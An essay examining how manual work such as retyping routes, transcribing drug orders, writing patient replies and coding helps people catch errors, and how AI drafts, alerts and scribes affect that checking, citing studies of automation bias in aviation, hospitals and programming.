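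Typing has its own risks. In one incident that Cardosi and Lennertz reviewed, an aircraft cleared to a point at 38° north flew towards 38°30′ north instead. They also cite a North Atlantic safety report covering 133 cases in 2020 in which aircraft strayed from their clearance or nearly did. Nine involved mistakes in entering, updating or deleting route points. In another 24, crews followed their original flight plan, or were about to, instead of the clearance they had received.

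Controllers caught 19 of those 24 errors before the aircraft left its cleared route, because automatic alerts or messages confirming the route showed that the aircraft's planned path differed from its clearance. This check works equally well whether the pilot typed the route or loaded it. But it would not catch the BALTO error, because the route in the computer matches the clearance.

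## Medical orders: advice that a clinician must turn into treatment

A drug order in a hospital passes through several people, whereas a pilot who types in a route change carries out the whole clearance alone. A physician decides on a treatment, perhaps after reading advice from a colleague or a computer, and writes the order. If the hospital uses paper, someone copies the order onto the medication sheet that the nurses work from. A pharmacist dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Everyone after the physician has to handle the order to do their own job, and may notice that it is wrong.

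*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) measured how often they do. Over six months in 1993, nurse investigators visited 11 units at two Boston teaching hospitals at least once a day, read patients' records and asked staff about drug errors. They counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have, and found 334 behind 264 incidents.

| Where the error arose | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient | Catch rate |
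|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Copying the order and checking the copy | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing by the pharmacy | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses caught 86% of the intercepted errors and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 physicians' errors that colleagues caught, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists eight. Nobody handles the drug after the nurse, so errors at the last stage, administration, almost always reached the patient. Some of the 126 errors at that stage were failures to catch an earlier error. If a patient received an overdose that a physician had ordered, the researchers counted errors at ordering, dispensing and administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse could each have stopped it.

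The 48% could be too high, because the investigators could not count errors that everyone had overlooked. It could also be too low, because staff corrected some errors without leaving a record, for example when a nurse questioned a telephone order and the physician changed it before the nurse wrote it down. Leape and colleagues thought the true rate might be considerably higher for this reason. Not all the catches came from implicit review. Hospital procedure required nurses to check each drug against the patient's recorded allergies, and the study did not separate errors they found by following procedure from errors they happened to notice.

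Colleagues caught 35 of the physicians' 50 wrong doses (70%), but only 28 of their 80 other errors (35%). A nurse who gives a drug every day knows roughly how much patients usually get, and may find it odd to open ten vials for one dose, but a poor choice between two plausible drugs looks like any other order. Most ordering errors happened because the physician didn't know enough about the drug or the patient, so colleagues could help if they knew something the physician did not. Although nurses stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, they still gave such drugs to five other patients.

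Staff elsewhere caught a far smaller share of errors. In *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events*, a study of hospitalised children in Ethiopia in 2014, staff intercepted 20 of 235 ordering errors (8.5%). In *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, staff at hospitals in Japan intercepted 12% of the errors that could have caused an injury but did not, compared with about 37% in Boston. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes 25 errors that doctors made when ordering cancer drugs. All 25 reached patients, although hospitals may be more likely to investigate errors that do.

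If an AI wrote the order and a physician approved it, the pharmacist and the nurse would still handle the drug, so these figures measure the checks that would remain. The physician would no longer turn advice into an order, and experiments with prescribing software provide better evidence about that step.

### From copied orders to computer entry

Hospitals have already removed one person from this chain, the unit secretary. In Boston in 1993, unit secretaries copied most orders by hand, though they had no medical training and often couldn't read the physician's writing. Of the 40 errors at this stage, 29 were mostly slips, such as swapping the doses of two drugs or writing "every six hours" for "every eight". Nurses and pharmacists made all 63 catches of physicians' errors, so the secretaries apparently made none. In the model of escaped errors, copying by hand added slips and had a catch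 rate of about zero, although nurses may have caught some errors by checking the copy.

At the Ethiopian hospital, by contrast, staff caught 15 of the 20 intercepted ordering errors during transcription. They made only 12 transcription errors, eight of which were caught later. Copying therefore seems to have prevented more errors than it caused, unless the pharmacist or the nurse would have caught the same 15 anyway. Even so, staff caught only about 6% of all ordering errors while copying.

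With computerised order entry, the physician types the order or selects it from menus, and it reaches the pharmacy and the nurses at the same time. One of the Boston hospitals had just introduced such a system. It offered only acceptable doses, rejected any order without a schedule and checked each drug against the patient's allergies. Leape and colleagues expected it to eliminate transcription errors. In early evaluations, order entry cut medication errors by 55% to 80%.

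Computerized order entry also introduced new errors. In 2005 Koppel and colleagues reported that a leading order-entry system often made certain mistakes more likely. For example, rigid ordering formats led physicians to enter wrong orders. Three quarters of the resident physicians had observed each of the problems the researchers highlighted, which suggested that the problems happened at least weekly.

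Later systems still have some of these problems. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (2020) concludes that electronic prescribing reduces errors overall, but that prescribers pick the wrong item from crowded lists or accept a default dose that doesn't suit the patient. A default lets a physician order a dose without having to think of one.

An incomplete order gives the next person a reason to think about it. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* (2014) examined 534 prescriptions that physicians had entered by computer in two intensive care units. More than half contained errors. Of the 360 errors, 337 were omissions, most often of the route or the fluid for diluting the drug. A nurse can't give the drug without finding out the missing details, and may notice other problems in the process. An AI that always wrote complete orders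 would prevent most of these errors, but nurses would no longer need to work out what the physician meant.

It may also matter whether people are entering their own orders or someone else's. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* compared physicians and nurses entering orders in the same system for newborns in Iran. Medication errors fell equally in both cases, but warnings intercepted errors at a rate of 4.5% when physicians entered the orders and 8.1% when nurses did. Perhaps people are more willing to accept a warning about an order that someone else wrote.

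### Entering a prescription despite the evidence

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the computer's warnings are wrong. In the experiment, 120 medical students in their final two years were asked to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to enter. One medicine on every list was clearly dangerous for that patient and should not have been prescribed.

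In a third of the cases, the students had no alerts. In another third, an alert appeared whenever they entered the dangerous medicine. In the rest, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. Students could remove the medicine or override the alert and give a reason. They could also open a standard drug reference from the alert or the order screen. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

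| Alerts | Cases where students missed the dangerous medicine | Cases where students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students entered every prescription themselves and saw alerts only afterwards, so they did the same manual work in all three conditions. But their catch rate for the dangerous medicine was 51% with no alerts and 22% when the alerts failed. Entering the order by hand apparently did little to protect them once they expected the software to find the problem. The *x* in the model of escaped errors can therefore fall by more than half when people think something else is checking, even if they still do the task by hand.

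Typing also added mistakes. Students made 314 errors besides the planted ones, roughly three for every ten cases. Most were transcription errors, in which students entered the wrong dose or frequency, or sometimes left out a medicine.

Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer cases to make students more dependent on the alerts, but neither had a measurable effect. Students missed nearly half the dangerous medicines even in short cases without alerts, so the short cases may not have been easy enough to reveal a difference.

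The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in some ways. The participants were students, no real patient was at risk, and the bad alerts combined two failures. A student who removed a medicine after a false alarm might have thought the case's error was fixed and stopped looking. The false alarms also differ from advice to give a drug, because following one meant removing an order. But students had trouble recognizing correct alerts as well as incorrect ones. When the alerts were correct, they still prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8% of cases, often because the patient regularly took it or needed treatment for the condition.

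Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists had no treatment to carry out, so the experiment shows only how strongly wrong advice can affect an expert's judgement.

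Physicians have also turned wrong advice into treatment for real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Someone had to order those drugs and did not catch the error while doing so.

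Clinicians in the studies covered by a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time, according to *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH. This effect is smaller than the one in the prescribing experiment, but the measure is also narrower. Clinicians could abandon a correct decision only if they had already made one, whereas many of Lyell's students may never have formed their own view about the medicine. People may therefore resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer before they see it, although the tasks differ too much for the two figures to establish this.

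### Seeing the mismatch and trusting the screen

PSQH also describes a hospital case in which a person noticed an error and went ahead anyway. A physician had ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, a drug for seizures. A staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name, in the pharmacy's order system. Someone on the ward had correctly copied the order by hand onto the medication record, and a nurse had checked the copy against the original and signed it.

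The nurse who fetched the drug from the ward's automated cabinet saw that the cabinet's screen did not match the medication record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient received one dose of long-acting diltiazem. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

Here the hand-copied record worked as a check. It preserved the correct order separately from the computer, and the nurse who carried out the order compared the two and noticed the difference, but then believed the wrong one. The nurse could have checked the physician's original order, but nothing in the task required that. A cabinet that stayed locked until someone resolved the mismatch would have made better use of the nurse's observation than one that left the nurse to choose.

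### Wrong advice from a language model

Prescribing alerts are short and follow fixed rules, but a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested how physicians respond to such answers in a randomised trial. All 44 participants had completed training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

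Half of the physicians received error-free advice. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. If the errors affected accuracy only on those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 23 percentage points.

These physicians had reasons to be careful. They had learned about the weaknesses of language models, could choose whether to consult one, and had to give their own diagnosis. An error rate of 50% also gave them more chances to become suspicious than a usually correct model would. But they were diagnosing written cases, so they could not examine a patient or see how one responded to treatment.

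Wrong answers can also offset the benefit of correct ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement.

None of these experiments included a group for whom the software itself placed the order or recorded the diagnosis, so they do not show how many more errors would go uncaught if it did. Clinicians who carried out the advice themselves often followed it when it was wrong, so replacing that step with approval may give up less protection than it seems. But approval would have the same problem, because the person approving would be at least as likely to expect the software to be right.

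### The US rule on independent review

US law already makes a clinician's ability to review advice a condition for exempting software from regulation. Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, its intended use must meet four conditions:

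1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

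The FDA finalized this guidance in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in tests. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data.

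Two examples in the guidance show that this information can determine whether a program counts as a device. One program ranks cancer drugs and another ranks treatments for depression, both by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the physician the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

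The condition concerns what clinicians are able to review, which may differ from what they do review. Lyell's students could open the drug reference directly from a false alarm, but they still accepted most of the false alarms. The FDA recognises this risk. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the independent-review condition. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours can't. The law firm Covington points out in its summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), that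 the FDA still has not explained where the line falls between the two.

The revision also relaxed the rules for software that recommends only one option. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list. A single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could cover software that recommends a specific antibiotic or drafts a treatment plan for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. The change makes the physician's review more important but removes one prompt for it, since a physician who no longer has to choose from a list can accept the recommendation without comparing options with the patient's needs.

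The guidance has less detail on software that does more than recommend. Software that offers clinicians sets of standard orders to choose from, such as those for admitting a patient to intensive care, can remain exempt if it meets the other conditions. Software is not exempt if it is meant to replace or direct a clinician's judgement. None of the FDA's examples is a program that places a drug order itself. Such a program would probably count as a device, since it would leave the clinician no decision to make. The status of a program that fills in a complete order and waits for a signature is harder to predict. The FDA considers the level of automation when it decides whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not specify how much automation is too much.

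Reviewing a finished order means checking both that the recommendation is sound and that the order matches it. Suppose an AI correctly recommends Dilantin and cites the right guideline, but then fills in an order for diltiazem. A physician could study the guideline, agree with the reasoning and still sign the wrong order.

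## Patient messages and notes: signing what the AI has written

Patients in many health systems write to their doctors through a *patient portal*, a secure website linked to their medical record. A pharmacist and a nurse still handle a drug order after the physician signs it, but a reply to a patient's message usually goes straight to the patient, who may have no way to tell if it is wrong.

Suppose a parent writes that a child has been vomiting since yesterday. A doctor writing the reply from scratch must first decide what is probably wrong and whether someone needs to see the child today. If an AI has already drafted a sympathetic paragraph about stomach viruses, the doctor can send it without deciding either. Many doctors will still think the case through, but they no longer have to in order to reply.

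When the AI analyses a patient's message, chooses a response and writes it, the doctor loses the chance to notice an error while carrying out the advice, and may also never form a separate opinion. Comparing AI-drafted replies with replies written from scratch therefore measures the loss of the doctor's own judgement together with any loss of implicit review. To isolate implicit review, researchers would need a third group of doctors who received the AI's advice in a line or two and wrote the message themselves.

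### Four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well doctors catch errors in drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages in a simulation, each with an AI-generated reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

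- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Only five noticed the child's ketoacidosis. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts unchanged. That leaves roughly four to eight for each error who edited the draft without fixing the error, so editing a draft does not necessarily mean the physician has checked it.

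The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Their catch rate of about a third is close to that of the students in Skitka's study, who caught 35% of wrong directives.

Nineteen of the 20 physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use. These opinions were understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no such error and the physicians had presumably missed most of the errors in the other four. Biro and colleagues suggested that seeing so many good drafts may have made the physicians less watchful.

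The experiment had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many of these errors the drafts caused. Their effect probably differed from one error to the next. A physician typing the drug's name would be unlikely to make the same slip, but could make another. One whose knowledge of vaccination was out of date would have written the same outdated advice. Writing the reply from scratch seems most likely to have helped with the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, because the physician would have had to come up with a diagnosis. Even then, some physicians might have thought of a stomach virus unprompted. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, students without alerts still missed about half of the dangerous medicines.

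### Replies with and without a draft

*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) compared answering patients by hand with editing AI drafts. The researchers prepared 100 invented messages from cancer patients, each with a short medical history. Six oncologists first answered 26 messages each by hand. They then each received 26 new messages with drafts by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could edit the drafts however they liked. The researchers did not tell them who or what had written the drafts.

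The edited replies stayed close to the AI drafts. The drafts averaged 169 words and the edited replies 160, while replies that oncologists wrote without a draft averaged 34. The researchers also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as education about the illness or instructions to come in. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but both differed clearly from what oncologists wrote without a draft.

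When the oncologists wrote replies on their own, they were more likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what they would do next. The drafts contained more explanation, self-care advice and plans for what to do if things got worse. Doctors who edited the drafts mostly kept this material. They often cut phrases such as "it is important" and added ones such as "to come in", but not often enough to match the amount of direct action in the replies they wrote on their own. The most worrying difference was fewer recommendations to seek urgent care, but the evidence for it is weaker. Two oncologists had answered some of the messages, and this difference was significant with only one of the two sets of answers.

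The oncologists judged that 12 of 156 drafts (7.7%) could have caused severe harm or death if sent unedited, and they generally changed these drafts more than the others. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this rate is now mainly of historical interest. It also excludes any dangers the oncologists overlooked, which the study had no way to count.

Doctors also made more changes when they thought an AI had written the draft. They believed the author was human in 31% of cases. Believing that a draft came from an AI might make doctors more critical, but the quality of the draft could also explain the difference, since a clumsy draft both looks machine-written and needs more editing.

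AI drafts made doctors agree more. When two oncologists answered the same message by hand, their agreement on what to include was barely better than chance, at 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With drafts, it rose to 0.52. Chen and colleagues point out that less variation could improve care. But it also means a second doctor who reads the same draft provides a less independent check than one who reads only the patient's message.

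### Asking the patient a question

If doctors disagree so much about what belongs in a reply, a reply that resembles the AI's draft is not necessarily worse than one that doesn't. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* Their data came from 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system. They trained models on 144,000 of these and built test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest.

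An AI judge compared each draft sentence by sentence with a clinician's reply and predicted what the clinician would have added and deleted. The best models would have reduced this editing by 25% to 26%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%. Most of the predicted changes therefore can't be taken as corrections of errors, since a competent colleague's reply would have needed about as many.

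Small models without special instructions or training tended to answer where a clinician would first have found out more, and this difference does look like more than a matter of taste. They asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, against 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan in 82%, against 19%. Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft said that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

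A doctor who writes a reply from scratch has to work out what to tell the patient, and may realise that there isn't enough information to answer yet. When reviewing an AI draft, the doctor instead has to notice that a question is missing from a message that reads as complete. But developers can reduce this problem. After training designed around what clinicians include in their replies, the same small models asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

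Dartmouth's announcement also contains the study's most quoted claim, that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write a reply. The study predicted the number of edits but did not measure how long they take, which the researchers have left for future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, said that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thought that a doctor who had to change 75% of a draft might be better off starting again, and guessed that the benefit becomes substantial once doctors edit less than 30%.

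### Reading in place of writing

Hospitals that have timed their doctors have found small time savings or none. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024 as they sent 919 replies. The clinicians could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or from a blank page, and the software did not let them send a draft straight away.

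| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median time before starting | Median time writing | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Opened the draft, kept almost none of it | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Opened the draft, kept more of it | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who made real use of a draft wrote for 14 seconds less but took 19 seconds longer to begin, so they saved almost no time overall. They may have spent the extra time checking the draft, or just reading it. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three groups may also have differed in difficulty.

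Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of the AI's text. Clinicians who opened a draft and deleted nearly all of it still wrote the reply themselves, although some may have opened the draft by mistake. One patient recovering from norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample, and the draft recommended waiting three weeks. The clinician looked up which test the patient was due to have, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A clinician who rewrites a draft in this way has settled the clinical question independently.

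Results from the United States are similar. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, although reviewing and editing could cancel out the gain. In an earlier study by Garcia and colleagues, summarised in Physician's Weekly, clinicians used the drafts only 20% of the time and replied no faster, but found them good for their well-being. Doctors may value a starting point even when it saves no time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the same pattern across hospital pilots, where few clinicians used the drafts and those who did nearly always had to edit them, but many still felt less burdened.

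Most of this evidence comes from older models, and clinicians may edit drafts from newer ones less heavily. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, a records company whose software many hospitals use, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts that the hospital produced with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing.

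Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but they also remove the main reason doctors have had to compose answers themselves. Checking then becomes optional, and in Lijo's model, a sensible worker chooses to check less as errors become rarer. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or establish whether the drafts were safe.

### Notes that doctors sign after a visit

Doctors also use *AI scribes*, which listen to consultations and draft notes for the medical record that the doctor reviews and signs. Unlike someone answering a portal message, the doctor has just spoken to the patient and can compare the draft with their own memory of the visit.

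The old way of working also led to mistakes, because doctors who typed notes during a visit had to listen and write at the same time. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses survey responses in which physicians said that a scribe reduced these mistakes, including typing errors. But some had also seen scribes record the wrong immunisations or invent diagnoses and examination findings. In the model of escaped errors, a scribe lowers *s*, but its own mistakes in writing the note raise *e*.

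The drafts contain many errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a second round of models tried to refute each reported error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note recorded a physical examination and described the rash.

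That percentage depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a sample of the same notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% as the reviewing models' strictness varied. Physicians' notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. These figures are all for unsigned drafts, so they describe what the doctor has to catch, not what reaches the record.

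Doctors catch at least some of the AI's mistakes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 visits and found that clinicians changed the facts far more often than the style. They most often edited orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while 7.2% of the edits concerned language style. But edits show only the problems that someone noticed, and so do the error reports that researchers collect from doctors, as in a randomised trial of two scribes by Lukac and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that doctors in that trial showed some improvement on measures of burnout, while the scribes kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies.

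### Errors left after the signature

To find out what doctors miss, researchers have to compare the original draft, the signed version and the facts of the case. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that did this for discharge documents at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to documents that staff assembled from standard templates or to documents that an AI drafted and a doctor then edited and signed. The analysis covered 59 template documents and 58 AI-drafted ones.

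| Error in the AI's draft | Number | Corrected before signing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation written out wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, yet at least 20 errors remained after they signed. The numbers are small, but the gap between invented statements and wrongly expanded abbreviations is too wide to be explained by chance. A doctor who knows the child did not have a symptom or test may notice an invented statement about it. A wrong expansion appears where the doctor expects a term, and it may be an ordinary medical term itself. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A doctor who writes the note by hand knows which one they mean, so the error arises because the AI does the writing.

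In both groups, none of the discrepancies in the physicians' version of the final records was serious. This is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, a true rate of one serious error in every 20 documents could have produced none by chance. The AI drafts brought no measurable benefit to families, who understood their child's care equally well with both kinds of document.

Review worked much better in an older use of speech software. According to the review article *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mainly gets words wrong, and a wrong word often makes no sense in context, whereas a scribe built on a language model writes fluent sentences whether or not they are true.

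Missing information may be the hardest problem to catch by reading, as *For the record* notes, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, though their own figure was 23.1%. Doctors who write their own notes can also forget things, but they have to go back over the visit to write them. Longer notes may also make checking harder. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which doctors with scribes spent modestly less time on documentation while their notes grew longer, so they had more text to check in less time.

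Despite these weaknesses, an edited AI draft can be better than a note written without AI. In a South Korean study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote up 50 cases both with and without AI drafts. JUCM reports that, on a scale of 1 to 5, the notes written with AI averaged 4.38 for correctness and 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.20 and 4.03 for those written without it. Each physician wrote up the same cases twice, so familiarity with them may have affected the comparison.

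The drafts scored higher for completeness before the physicians edited them (4.34) than after. The physicians may have cut details they considered unnecessary, or something the next doctor would need. The model of escaped errors leaves out the second possibility because it assumes that reviewers only remove errors.

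## Suggested code: pasting, retyping and rewriting

A programmer can run a suggested function to see whether it works, while a doctor cannot test a drafted reply before sending it. Programmers can also paste an AI's suggestion into their program, retype it, or adapt it and write parts of it themselves. Pasting takes almost no effort, retyping takes time, and adapting takes thought, so comparing them may show which kind of work makes people inspect what an AI gives them.

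The choice matters because some faulty code appears to work. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which one participant asked an AI assistant for a function that would open a file only if it was in a folder called "/safedir". The assistant's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and the participant used it. But "/safedir/../private.txt" also begins that way, and it leads to a file outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one level". Testing the function on ordinary files would not reveal the flaw.

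A programmer could retype that code accurately without thinking about the two dots, just as a pilot can enter a wrong route without a typing error. Someone writing the function from scratch would have to work out how to tell whether a file is in the folder. That might help, but half of the 14 participants who worked without AI also wrote functions that failed to block such addresses.

### Retyping code while learning a new library

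The best-known comparison of pasting and retyping comes from an experiment about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Nearly all had been coding for at least four years, but none had used Trio. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Half of the participants had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct answer to either task.

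Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, participants who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant.

The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more about debugging because they had more errors to fix. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it worked. In the model of escaped errors, such errors count against doing the work by hand, but here they may have taught people to recognise faults.

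Participants with AI also differed in how they used its code. Nine pasted it, nine retyped it, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Those who pasted finished fastest, while those who retyped took about as long as people without AI. But Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between the two groups. The four who mostly wrote their own code asked the AI only for clarification. They were relatively fast and did well on the quiz.

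In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke was baffled that anyone would retype AI-generated code. He calculated that AI users would have been about 25% faster than people working without AI if the retypers were excluded. He also questioned the use of GPT-4o, which was already an old model. The model's age matters less when comparing pasting with retyping, because the assistant could solve both coding tasks.

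Sample size is a bigger problem. Judging by the spread of scores in the whole experiment, a comparison of nine people with nine others has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. That is larger than the difference in scores between participants with and without AI, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect of retyping. Participants also chose whether to paste or retype, and weaker programmers may have chosen differently from stronger ones.

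What people asked the AI seemed to matter more than how they moved its code. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
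| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people who asked follow-up questions had first copied or pasted the AI's code, much like the four who had the AI write everything. Two people are far too few to establish that the questions raised their scores. Anthropic also points out that the analysis does not show cause and effect. The four who kept asking the AI to check their code may have scored lowest because they were struggling from the start.

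### Making learners work with the code

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided self-selection by assigning people to different ways of handling code. They recruited 82 students from a university course on data structures and divided them into eight groups of 10 or 11. One group received AI-generated code with an explanation and could use it straight away. The other seven each had to do something with the code first. After four tasks with AI, all the students solved two similar tasks without it.

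One group had to type over a pale copy of every line while explanations of each expression appeared on screen. The idea came from earlier research in which typing over worked examples improved learning. This group spent an average of 1,033 seconds on a task, compared with 596 for students who could use the code immediately. Kazemitabaar and colleagues associate the technique with lower performance than the best techniques, and students found it physically demanding. One student said it encouraged attention to small details but forced people to follow the AI's algorithm, which left less room for critical thinking.

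Students did best when they had to choose the correct next step from several options before they saw the line of code for it. They averaged 58.3 on the later tasks, against 31.5 for the group that could use the code immediately. Two other groups averaged 54.1. One put shuffled lines of code in the right order, and the other followed the program step by step and predicted its values.

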